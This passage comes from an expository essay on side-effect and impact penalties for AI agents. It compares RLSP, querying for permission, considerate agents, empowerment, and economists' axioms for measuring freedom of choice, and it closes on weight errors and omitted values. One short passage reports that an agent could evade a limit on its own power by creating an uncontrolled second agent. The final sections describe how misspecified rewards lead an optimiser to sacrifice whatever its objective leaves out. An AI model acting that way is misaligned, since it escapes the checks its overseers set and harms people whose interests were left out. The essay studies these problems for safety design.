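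| Batteries, with a reward for the train | Use up a battery to keep the train running | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, with no reward for the train | The same | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Distant vase | Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The battery is the object in these worlds most like an egg, because it can't be replaced and is there to be used. Relative reachability penalises the robot for using it, whereas RLSP inferred from the running train and the loss of one of the two original batteries that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she didn't want batteries. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these two preferences are almost impossible to tell apart from a single state, and a robot that acted on the wrong one might waste batteries. Similarly, a half-empty egg box beside an omelette suggests that eggs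 are for eating, but a full box could look like a collection that Alice wants to preserve.

The distant vase is a more serious failure for anyone who wants to protect heirlooms. It stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. RLSP gave it a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it. People tend to keep their most precious things out of the way, where survival provides the least evidence that anyone cares about them. When the researchers had the robot treat every starting point for Alice as equally likely, some possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. That wouldn't protect an heirloom in a locked cabinet unless the model also covered the day somebody put it there.

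The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If its guess is too short, almost any goal could explain what it sees. If its guess is too long, it still learns what not to break, because a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at learning what to do, since two apples picked in a hundred steps look like a lack of interest in apples. In these tests, a robot with a bad guess did no worse than if it had followed its stated reward.

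Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere with other agents because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train example is some evidence against this. RLSP put no weight on the train's position and let it run, whereas a cruder penalty on any departure from the starting features made the robot break the train immediately to stop it. But the moving train is an easier test than a customer eating sushi, because the eaten sushi can't be restored.

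RLSP would have two limits even if all its inferences were sound. First, the researchers wrote the features by hand, and a feature that counts broken vases gives the heirloom and a cheap vase the same weight. Second, RLSP infers that people care about something only if their actions have preserved it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots and possibly an important one for more capable systems.

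A later version, described in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), also learns the features, by training a neural network to summarise states. Other networks predict what the person did just before a given state and what the world looked like then. The algorithm simulates the past from the observed state, then simulates forwards from that past under its current estimate of the reward. If the observed vase is whole but the current estimate is that the user wants it broken, the backward simulation contains a whole vase and the forward one a broken vase. The algorithm adjusts the estimate to reduce this mismatch.

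They tested it on simulated bodies that move under realistic physics. In one test, a running figure called Half-Cheetah was given between 1 and 50 snapshots of an expert and had to learn which way to run. The algorithm earned between 35% and 59% of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewards similarity to the snapshots, did better at running backwards, scoring 12,443 points from one snapshot against the full algorithm's 5,730. But it scored at most 6 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, where the full algorithm scored over 300. Trying to keep things as they were found is therefore nearly as informative as reconstructing the past for some tasks, but useless for others.

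None of this tests side effects at the larger scale. For the vase and train worlds, the researchers used hand-written features again, and the new algorithm recovered the desired behaviour wherever the old one had. They found the backward models hard to train well. They also warn that many people shape a real room, while the method assumes only one, and that a messy room may mean only that its owner was too busy to tidy it.

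### Asking before changing anything

A robot that can't tell from the room whether the vase matters could ask a person. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the agent sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the unsure ones as forbidden until somebody tells it otherwise, so its "safely-optimal" policy is the best one that never enters a state in which a forbidden or unsure feature differs from its starting value.

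Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which questions could matter. In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a switch in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. It may not know whether it is allowed to dirty the carpet or move a box that might contain something fragile. The algorithm finds the best route under different combinations of permissions and keeps only the features that some best route would change. It discards one box and one door because no best route changes them. The remaining four features give 16 possible combinations of permissions, and a shortcut lets the algorithm skip solving 11 of them.

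If the agent may ask only once, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question it would regret least in the worst case. Let $c$ be the set of features that the user would in fact allow it to change, and let $u(q,c)$ be the value of the best permitted policy after it has asked about the features in $q$. The maximum regret of a question is

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\ \big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

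and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose that a route through a vase is worth 10, a route over a rug is worth 8, and a route round both is worth 5. If the robot asks about the vase, the worst case is that only the rug was allowed, and it ends up with 5 when it could have had 8. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that only the vase was allowed, and it ends up with 5 when it could have had 10. It therefore asks about the vase.

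The formula contains no probabilities, so the robot asks about the vase even if hardly anyone would agree to have it broken. That makes the question less useful than it could be, but not dangerous, because the robot keeps to the long way round if the person refuses. In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best heuristic they knew of.

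Asking the user handles the egg and the heirloom with very little information. The user says once that eggs are fine, and the robot cooks. When the robot asks about the vase in the doorway, the user recognises it as the heirloom and says no. The robot doesn't need a model of how heirlooms differ from other vases, because the user's answer accounts for the difference. Each feature in effect has a weight of either zero or infinity, and the user does the weighing before answering.

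The rule is strict, though: the robot needs permission even to open a door that it will close again. The rule also measures change from the starting state, which brings back a difficulty with the sushi. If the dish is an unknown feature and a customer is about to eat it, the robot has to prevent the meal or conclude that it has no safe policy. The basic method also assumes that the agent has a complete model of its world and that a person's answer about one box is no evidence about the next, although someone who has refused permission for nine boxes might expect the robot to infer something about the tenth.

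Sometimes the agent knows of no safe way to do its task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an algorithm for this case. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If the heirloom is in the only doorway, one refusal proves that there is no safe policy, and the robot can report that it can't do the task.

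### Using other people's goals

The methods so far are based on what matters to one user. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, argue that an agent should consider how its actions affect everyone else acting in the same place, because an effect that one person likes may harm another. They contrast this with relative reachability and AUP, which measure only what the agent itself could do later.

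In their basic version, the agent finishes its task before the others act. It receives its own reward as usual, and when it reaches a final state $s'$ it also receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a possible value function, which gives how well somebody could expect to do from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The paper calls $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". $\alpha_1$ multiplies the agent's own reward, and an agent with $\alpha_2 = 0$ ignores everyone else. In gridworld experiments, changing the coefficients produced behaviour that ranged from self-centred to selfless.

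This addition rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. A second version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so the agent loses reward if it leaves somebody worse off than at the start but gains nothing by leaving them better off. A third uses only the lowest $V(s')$ among the value functions with nonzero probability, to guard against rare disasters.

The choice between these versions can determine what happens to the widow's bucket in Armstrong's example. Suppose kicking it into the pool lowers the widow's value from 10 to 0 and raises each of eleven swimmers' values from 1 to 2, because the pool was a little low. Suppose also that the twelve value functions are equally probable and $\gamma\alpha_2 = 1$.

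| How the agent combines the values | Change in its reward from kicking the bucket |
|---|---|
| Average | +0.08 |
| Average, ignoring gains | −0.83 |
| Lowest value | −1 |
| Lowest value, with a thirteenth person who has 0 either way | 0 |

The robot has a reason to kick the bucket under a plain average, but a reason not to if it ignores gains. If it uses the lowest value, its behaviour depends on a bystander whom the kick doesn't affect, because if that bystander is already at 0, the lowest value stays at 0 however much the widow loses. The physical facts give no reason to choose one row over another.

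Alamdari and colleagues also allow a separate coefficient for each person, and a version that considers only whoever would be worst off. That version multiplies each person's expected value by their coefficient before taking the minimum. If all the values are positive, raising the widow's coefficient makes her product less likely to be the minimum, so the agent pays less attention to her. If the values are negative, as when they measure costs, raising her coefficient makes the agent pay more attention to her.

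The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may also put off finishing if the term is likely to be negative. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will eventually stop if there is no discounting, each step reduces its total reward, and it has some policy that is certain to finish. For agents that act at the same time as other people, they propose adding a share of everyone's expected reward at every step. An agent that carries a borrowed tool around all day then has a reason to return it, since others need it for their own work.

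All of this assumes the agent already has a probability distribution over value functions. If the designer assigns equal probability to "reach state $s$" for every state, the measure counts all lost options equally. For the distribution to include the widow's real concerns, someone has to learn them. The values also need a common scale, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles that person's influence on the average. The paper mentions an alternative that needs less information, in which the agent finishes in a state where other people can still use their skills. The agent would then need to know what people can do, but not which of those things they want to do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the approach to pluralistic alignment, the problem of serving people whose values differ.

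### Measuring what people are able to do

The version that preserves skills is close to a more general proposal to measure people's options instead of the agent's. *AvE* (Du et al., 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", has an assistant increase a person's empowerment instead of trying to infer their goal. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between someone's actions and the future state, or roughly how much of the future they can determine through their actions. If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different end states the person can bring about.

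Measuring other people's options corrects a fault in measures of the agent's own options. The gridworld in *Be Considerate* has a factory that nobody can enter without a key, and there is only one key. An agent that finishes its work and keeps the key has lost no options, because it can still go anywhere and can put the key back at any time. But everyone else is locked out, and a measure of other people's options would count that loss.

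Measuring human power may also close a loophole. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get round a limit on increases in its own power by building a second agent that it doesn't control, because the measure doesn't count what the second agent can do. A measure of human power doesn't depend on which machine took the power away, so it still falls if the second agent locks people out of the factory.

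But counting the person's options instead of the robot's doesn't change how much weight each option gets. Suppose the person in the kitchen, like the robot, can break things but not mend them. That person starts with four reachable states, or 2 bits of empowerment. Breaking either the egg or the heirloom vase leaves two states, or 1 bit, so human empowerment treats the two losses as equal, just as relative reachability did.

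Maximising options could also give an agent a reason to interfere with the world around it. Krakovna and colleagues warn of this when an agent maximises its own empowerment, and something similar could happen when it maximises a person's. People want many of their options in order to use them up, but an assistant that maximises only the number of options might try to delay a customer's meal, because eating the sushi leaves the customer with one option fewer.

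With several people, the designer also has to decide how to combine their power. Suppose two people can each reach four states, and a robot could change this to eight for one and two for the other. The total number of options would rise from 8 to 10, so a robot that maximises that total would make the change. Total empowerment would stay at 4 bits, since $2 + 2 = 3 + 1$, so a robot that maximises it would be indifferent. The worse-off person's options would fall from four to two, so a robot that maximises those would not make the change.

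Heitzig and Potham (2025) make such choices openly in their metric of human power. It measures how well people could pursue a wide variety of possible goals, and combines the results in a way that is averse to inequality and risk. Knowing more about the world won't settle how averse it should be, because that is a question about fairness.

Choosing which goals to count is also a value judgment. If every conceivable goal counts equally, losing the egg is as great a loss as losing the heirloom, because random goals give no reason to rank one above the other. If the designer favours goals that people plausibly have, the heirloom gets more protection, but the designer needs to know something about people to list those goals. Some goals also conflict. A robot that puts a vase out of reach of the owner's neighbour takes away the neighbour's power to break it while protecting the owner's power to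 keep it. The neighbour's lost power counts as a loss only if breaking other people's vases is on the list.

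## The same dispute over measuring freedom of choice

Economists and political philosophers have argued since at least the early 1980s over whether the size of a set of options can measure freedom. They start from a person's opportunity set, which contains every option open to that person. The person will end up with exactly one of these options. For example, they disagree about whether a shopper who can choose from fifteen jams has more freedom of choice than one who can choose from twelve.

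Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions has to rank sets of options by how many options each contains. They did not recommend this ranking and called counting a "naive principle". Much of the later work is about which of the assumptions to give up.

### Three axioms that leave only counting

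Write $A \succ B$ if set $A$ offers more freedom than set $B$, and $A \sim B$ if they offer the same amount. The three axioms, as Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, present them, are:

1. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, so $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$. Neither leaves anything to choose.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
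3. Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order. If $x$ is in neither set, $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\}$ offers at least as much as $B \cup \{x\}$.

The theorem also assumes that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, then $A$ offers at least as much as $C$. Together, the assumptions imply that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ if and only if $A$ has at least as many options.

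The proof works by swapping options one at a time. Suppose one commuter can take the train or the bus, and another can cycle or walk. The first axiom gives $\{\text{bus}\} \sim \{\text{cycle}\}$. Adding the train to both sets gives $\{\text{train, bus}\} \sim \{\text{train, cycle}\}$ by the third axiom. The first axiom also gives $\{\text{train}\} \sim \{\text{walk}\}$, and adding cycling to both sets gives $\{\text{train, cycle}\} \sim \{\text{walk, cycle}\}$. The two commuters are therefore equally free, by transitivity. Enough swaps turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. When one set has one more option than the other, the proof starts from $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ and adds further options to both sides, and the larger set always ranks higher.

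### What carries over to the kitchen

Equal counting of states gives the same ranking under one condition. Leave out chance and discounting, and let $\mathcal{R}(s)$ be the set of states the robot can reach from $s$. Relative reachability is then the number of states in $\mathcal{R}(s')$ that are missing from $\mathcal{R}(s)$, divided by $|S|$. If $\mathcal{R}(s)$ lies wholly inside $\mathcal{R}(s')$, which is the case whenever the robot has only closed things off, the score is

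$$\frac{|\mathcal{R}(s')| - |\mathcal{R}(s)|}{|S|}$$

and a lower score always means a larger reachable set. In the kitchen, both methods put the untouched room first with four states, then the broken egg and the broken vase in a tie with two each, then the room with both broken.

The methods disagree when the robot's action also makes new states reachable. Suppose one action loses a single state, while another loses two but unlocks a cupboard that gives access to five new ones. Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks the second action higher because it leaves more options. Relative reachability doesn't count gains, so it penalises the second action twice as heavily as the first.

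An opportunity set also leaves out why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a man who can't become a football player. He has arguably lost more freedom if the state bars black people from football teams than if a physical handicap rules out the career, but the same careers remain open to him either way. For impact measures, an inaction baseline partly solves this problem by separating the robot's own effects from everyone else's.

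The theorem applies less well to the robot's kitchen than the ranking does. Its axioms cover every possible set of options, but the kitchen produces only four reachable sets, one for each state the room can be in. Only one of those sets contains a single state, so the first axiom has no pair of sets to apply to. A ranking in which losing the vase is worse than losing the egg satisfies all three axioms on those four sets. To derive the tie between egg and vase, a defender of equal counting has to judge sets that can't occur in this kitchen. They have to hold that a room stuck forever with a whole vase and a broken egg offers the same freedom as one stuck forever with a whole egg and a broken vase.

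The economist Amartya Sen rejected judgements of that kind. In an example quoted by Barberà and colleagues, he wants to walk the short distance home from the office. He compares being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. Each set contains one option, so the two are equal under the first axiom, which Sen thought absurd because he would rather walk. The second axiom has a similar problem, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. The problem remains with larger sets, because counting options gives three dreadful jobs the same score as three good ones.

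A penalty large enough to stop a robot from breaking an heirloom has to reflect what the lost option was worth. A defender of counting options equally could reply that Sen has confused freedom with its value, because a person with one option has no choice, however pleasant the option is. That may be right about the word "freedom", but it doesn't help a designer set the penalty.

### Two cars and a train

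Someone who accepts the first two axioms still has reason to doubt the third. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, cites an example from Pattanaik and Xu's own paper. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car. But under the first axiom $\{\text{train}\}$ and $\{\text{red car}\}$ offer equal freedom, and under the third they must remain equal when a blue car is added to both.

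The problem lies in the third axiom, which assumes that an option's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the set, but the blue car nearly duplicates the red car and not the train. The first axiom isn't at fault, because the judgement holds even for a traveller who likes the train and the red car equally. Counting nine positions of a whole egg as nine states causes the same problem as counting nine colours of car as nine options.

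In later work, the same two economists proposed counting groups of similar options instead of single ones. *Diversity*, by Nehring and Puppe, explains that the rule divides a set into the fewest possible groups of mutually similar options and counts the groups. Two cars make one group, and a car and a train make two. The rule needs only a yes-or-no judgment of similarity for each pair of options. But it can't represent degrees of similarity, such as a bus being more like a train than a bicycle is, and somebody still has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

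### Options that a reasonable person might choose

Jones and Sugden, who proposed the first axiom in 1982, also suggested a way to bring in preferences without asking what one particular person wants. They considered all the preferences a reasonable person might have in that person's position. An option is significant in a set if at least one of those preferences ranks it strictly above every other option in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged.

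Barberà and colleagues show that this contradicts the first axiom, though it sounds like a direct answer to Sen. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Walking is significant, so $\{\text{walk, hop}\} \succ \{\text{hop}\}$. The first axiom gives $\{\text{hop}\} \sim \{\text{walk}\}$. Hopping is insignificant, so $\{\text{walk}\} \sim \{\text{walk, hop}\}$. Together, these rankings imply that $\{\text{walk, hop}\}$ offers more freedom than itself.

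Sen would give up the first axiom. Sugden later gave a reason to doubt the rule about significant options instead. If choice is valuable because it exercises a person's judgement, three evenly matched options may offer more of that value than the same three plus a fourth that is obviously best, since choosing from the larger set takes no judgement.

Pattanaik and Xu later turned the idea of reasonable preferences into two counting rules. The first counts only the options in a set that are some reasonable person's favourite among those available. The second compares two sets by discarding any option that every reasonable person would give up for something in the other set, then making the same count for each. The first rule still gives hopping and walking one point each, because hopping is everyone's favourite when it is the only option. The second gives walking one point and hopping none.

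Both rules are easy to apply to a kitchen, though neither was designed for one. Suppose all reasonable people care most that the vase is whole, but some want to keep the egg and others want it broken for a cake.

| What the robot has broken | First rule: favourites among the reachable states | Second rule: score against the untouched kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Not applicable |
| The egg | 1 | 1 to 2 |
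| The vase | 2 | 0 to 2 |

Under the first rule, breaking the vase is harmless and breaking the egg is not. Once the vase is gone, people still disagree about the egg, so both remaining states are somebody's favourite. The second rule avoids this mistake, because everyone would swap either of those states for one with a whole vase. It also ranks the room with a broken egg above the room with a broken vase, by 1 to 0. So to protect the vase, the rule has to compare what remains with what the robot took away, as well as restrict the count to reasonable options.

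Jones and Sugden assumed that the set of reasonable preferences was given. Barberà and colleagues point out that it could instead contain the preferences that people in a society actually have. This choice could determine how a measure treats the loss of an heirloom. A reasonable person in the family's position would presumably want to keep it, while many people in the town wouldn't care. A designer might also refuse to call any preference unreasonable, so that a wish for a broken vase is no less reasonable than a wish for a whole one. Every option is then somebody's favourite, so none can be discarded, and both rules count all the options equally.

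### Weighting what the options have in common

Environmental economists face a version of this problem when they decide which species to save. Extinction is about as irreversible as a loss can be, but a count of species gives the last rhinoceros the same score as one of several hundred similar beetles. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure the diversity of a set by the attributes its members have. In their handbook chapter they write the measure as

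$$v(S) = \sum_{A \cap S \neq \emptyset} \lambda_A$$

Here $A$ is the group of all objects that share some attribute, such as all mammals, and $\lambda_A$ is the weight of that attribute, which can't be negative. The sum counts an attribute exactly once if at least one member of $S$ has it.

The chapter uses whales, rhinoceroses and sharks as its example. Suppose the features peculiar to whales have a weight of 2, those peculiar to rhinos 2 and those peculiar to sharks 3, and being a mammal has a weight of 4. The three species together are worth 11. If rhinos die out, the value falls by only 2, because whales, which are also mammals, remain. If whales are already extinct, losing rhinos lowers the value by 6, because no mammals remain. In general, under this formula, an object never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it.

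The same method applies to cars and trains. If "car" and "train" each have a weight of 5 and each colour has a weight of 0.1, the two cars are worth 5.2 together, and the blue car and the train are worth 10.1. Counting options equally is the special case in which each option has a single attribute, with a weight of 1, that no other option shares.

For the kitchen, let $S$ be the set of reachable states, and give "the vase is whole" a weight of 9 and "the egg is whole" a weight of 1. The untouched room then has a value of 10. Breaking the egg lowers the value by 1 and breaking the vase lowers it by 9, as with weights on goals. Giving the egg nine possible positions would not change these values, provided the weight is on the egg being whole and not on its position.

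The formula also handles a box of eggs better than relative reachability does. If what matters is having at least one whole egg left, the formula gives no penalty for breaking the first eleven eggs in a box of twelve and the full penalty for breaking the last. Under relative reachability, breaking the first egg accounts for half of the maximum score, and breaking the twelfth adds almost nothing.

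Supplying the weights is much harder. With $n$ objects there are $2^n - 1$ possible attributes, since any group of objects might share one. The four states of the kitchen give 15 possible attributes. A kitchen with ten breakable things has 1,024 states, so the number of possible attributes has more than 300 digits.

It would be far easier to ask people only how different two things are. Nehring and Puppe define the difference between $x$ and $y$ as $v(\{x,y\}) - v(\{y\})$, the amount that $x$ adds when $y$ is the only other object, so there are at most $n(n-1)$ numbers to find. They prove that these numbers are enough in some cases, such as a hierarchy, like a family tree of species, in which any two attributes either don't overlap or fit one inside the other. In a hierarchy, the diversity that an object adds to a set is its difference from the nearest object already there.

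A room full of objects that can each be in one of two conditions is not one of those cases. Nehring and Puppe call this structure a hypercube, and the five points in one of their examples show the problem. The points can be translated into settings of four lamps, A, B, C and D. In the first set, a person can choose between four settings: all off, C and D on, A and C on, or B and C on. In the second set, "A and D on" replaces "B and C on", so lamp B is never on. If each lamp's being on and each lamp's being off has a weight of 1, the first set is worth 8 and the second 7. Answers about pairs would not reveal this difference, because any two settings within either set differ in exactly two lamps.

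This bears on Vaniver's suggestion that designers could teach a machine about values by asking people how different two situations are. The answers would help in a simple hierarchy, but they may miss the loss of a whole kind of option in a room with many independent objects.

### Why keep a count at all

The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a similar objection to counting in 1979, when he compared traffic lights with restrictions on religion. A city's traffic lights might stop drivers a million times a day, while a ban on worship would stop most believers about once a week. If each blocked action counts equally, the traffic lights are the greater restriction. Hardly anyone would agree, and the obvious explanation is that worship matters more to people than crossing a junction without waiting.

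Ian Carter, a political philosopher who wrote a book on measuring freedom, can accept that explanation and still defend a count. In an interview with Costella (2021), published as *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter distinguished two kinds of value. The freedom to worship has specific value, which depends on what worship is worth. Freedom also has non-specific value, which doesn't depend on what in particular a person is free to do. To find out how much of this non-specific value someone has, we need to know how much freedom they have overall, without first marking each option as good or bad. A measure that weights options by their worth reflects the value of worship and driving, and on Carter's view, calling that value "freedom" adds nothing. He accepts that both kinds of value matter, so the ban on worship can be much worse than the traffic lights without being a larger loss of freedom.

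*The importance of liberty is not in its value* disputes the second kind of value, arguing against Carter that freedom is only a condition for performing valuable actions and adds no value of its own. If so, losing an option that nobody would ever have reason to use doesn't matter, and there is no separate value for a count of options to measure.

Garnett gives reasons for keeping a count of options that hold even if freedom isn't valuable in itself. A government may be wrong about which options are valuable, and people learn from others who live in ways they disapprove of. People also need room to act on their own judgement, and the government shouldn't force on them values that they reasonably reject. The first reason resembles Turner's argument that designers make mistakes and need to be able to correct them. The last concerns citizens who disagree, and it matters little for a household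 robot, which has no duty to be impartial between a family that loves its heirloom and a stranger who doesn't. It would matter more for a system whose actions affect a whole city.

But having more options isn't always good insurance against a mistake. If a blue car turns out not to be the best way to travel, a train is a more useful alternative than a red car. A fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke offers hardly more than a fridge with fifty. Garnett concludes that the reasons for neutrality mostly support variety. However, judgements of variety depend on practical interests. A baseball pitcher seems more like a shortstop (another baseball position) than like a poet, but someone who sorted careers by first letter would group the pitcher with the poet. Garnett keeps a plain count as a third component, beside specific value and variety, in case our way of sorting things is mistaken.

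Sugden objected in 2003 that even a plain count needs a way of dividing up the world. Carter proposed measuring freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person could make, and Sugden asked why anyone should prefer a physicist's description to a biologist's or an artist's. Barberà and colleagues note that a count is no use for infinite sets, and that Pattanaik and Xu allowed volume as a substitute. The choice of description can reverse a ranking. Suppose one robot can move at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, and another at any speed from 2 to 3. The first has the wider range of speeds, 2 against 1, but the second has the wider range of squared speeds, 5 against 4, and squared speed is proportional to kinetic energy.

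Carter answered by separating three meanings of "neutral". A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the degree that it doesn't favour any of a given set of ethical positions. It is value-independent if one can justify its definition without appealing to ethics. He told Costella that Sugden may have shown that no measure of freedom is value-independent, but that a measure only has to be value-free. Relative reachability is value-free because its formula contains no ethical terms, even if the designer chose the list of states with people's concerns in mind. Critics can therefore also be right that values enter through the list. But a value-free formula can still give the egg and the vase the same score, so Carter's distinction clarifies what "neutral" means without making the measure more useful.

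Garnett's combination is more practical. Leaving variety aside, suppose a robot's penalty takes 80% of its score from weights on goals and 20% from relative reachability. The designer gave the vase a weight of 0.9, gave the egg 0, and forgot about a photograph on the counter. Breaking the vase first scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. Breaking the egg or the photograph first scores $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. At $\beta = 100$, the robot makes an omelette, losing 10 of its 50 points, but won't break the vase in the doorway for 50. It will also give up as much as 10 points to avoid breaking the photograph, which the weights alone would not protect. If the robot has already broken three eggs, it will give up only 1.25 points to protect the photograph, because each breakage adds half as much to the count as the one before.

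## How much must be known about values, and what can then be proved

The main objection to weighting is that a designer would have to find out what people care about before writing the penalty. The reversibility criterion was meant to avoid the need to specify values, so with weighting it seems to save no work.

This objection assumes that setting the weights takes as much knowledge as giving a complete account of what people want. Several researchers in this debate think it takes much less.

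### Part of what people value

Armstrong used the bucket to argue that no measure can do without human preferences, but he thought that low impact and similar approaches "require some but not all of human preferences", because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Members of a family may disagree about whether an heirloom vase is beautiful, who should inherit it and whether to sell it, but the designer only needs to know that none of them wants a robot to smash it.

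Armstrong doesn't say how large this shared part is, and it probably varies a lot. If one neighbour loves an old tree and another wants the light it blocks, they may disagree even about whether felling it is a loss.

This is compatible with Krakovna's test, that a measure should need less information about preferences than general value learning does, and Armstrong told her they were in full agreement. She suggested that a designer could choose auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about, and rely on generalisation for the rest. She wrote that choosing the goals might not be easy, but seemed unlikely to be as hard as learning values in general. She also warned that if a measure can't filter out things like air currents, it will penalise harmless actions along with harmful ones, so any gain in safety will make the system much less useful. She thought the best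 way to find out how well the approach would work was to try the measures in larger environments, such as Atari games. SafeLife was a step in that direction, but it had only one kind of fragile object, so it couldn't show whether a sample of goals protects things outside the sample.

Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed that preventing catastrophe takes very few ethical concepts. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions rather than good results). Under this hypothesis, there is a set of features of how events unfold in a world model, each with a value of 0 or less, that meets three conditions: people can understand the features, humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near 0, and a system can feasibly keep them there. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing at a concert, where it is enough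 to keep the sound below 80 decibels and nobody has to understand music.

Dalrymple's main candidate for such a feature is that an AI system doesn't cross the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. He hopes to define boundaries with Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that carry all the influence between an inside and an outside. The rule would cover violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary, but not cancer, which develops inside it. Dalrymple accepts such gaps because he wants to allow time for the harder problem of specifying what is good. He thinks a partial list might be enough for a few weeks, but relying on one for decades would be much riskier. Even the short list may need more ethics than it first appears to, since a surgeon also crosses a patient's boundary, and the difference between surgery and assault depends largely on consent.

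The hypothesis is only about catastrophes, and a broken vase isn't one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a vase to make that distinction. They compare an agent's expected performance $V$ with two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their preferences, roughly as if all the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

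$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers expected performance to 3.9 is catastrophic to degree $\eta = 0.5$. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only slightly. Dalrymple's hypothesis could therefore be true even if the heirloom gets broken. A designer who wants to prevent only large values of $\eta$ may need to know very little about values, but a designer who wants to protect the vase has to know that people care about it.

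### Small errors and missing items

How accurate do the weights have to be? Suppose that an action's score is $d = \sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss of item $i$, from 0 to 1, and the weights are not negative and sum to 1. If the designer uses weights $w'_i$ instead of the right ones, simple algebra limits the error in the score:

$$|d' - d| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w'_i - w_i|$$

The factor of one half appears because both sets of weights sum to 1, so the total excess weight on some items equals the total shortfall on others. The error is largest when an action destroys every item with too much weight and leaves the rest alone, or does the reverse.

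Suppose the vase should have a weight of 0.9 and the egg 0.1, but the designer writes 0.8 and 0.2. The absolute changes add up to 0.2, and no score is wrong by more than half of that, which is 10 points at $\beta = 100$. The errors can add up when the robot compares two plans, because the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 points too low and the penalty for breaking the egg is 10 points too high. The robot may therefore choose a plan that is worse than the best one, by at most 20 points. This supports weighting, because roughly correct weights give roughly correct penalties.

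The limit applies to a penalty that is applied once. A small error that recurs at every step can do much more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a valuable final goal through an intermediate one. The true reward for the final goal is a large number $M$, and the only mistake in the agent's reward is a bonus of $M/20$ for being at the intermediate goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent must wait a very long time in an ordinary state. If $M$ is 100 and the wait is a thousand steps, reaching the final goal averages about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5. So the agent stays at the intermediate goal and never reaches the one people wanted.

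Leaving an item off the list is a worse mistake than giving it a slightly wrong weight. Suppose the right weights are 0.4 for the vase, 0.1 for the egg and 0.5 for a photograph on the counter. The designer forgets the photograph and writes 0.8 for the vase and 0.2 for the egg. The vase still counts four times as much as the egg, as it should, so checking the proportions won't reveal the mistake. But destroying the photograph scores 0, however much the photograph matters. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because any multiple of 0 is 0. The inequality above still holds and gives a possible error of 0.5, but the designer can't calculate that without knowing about the photograph.

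### What optimisation does to whatever is left out

A robot that ignores the photograph might leave it alone by luck. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show why the photograph may not stay safe if the robot keeps optimising. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, every attribute has a minimum, and the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

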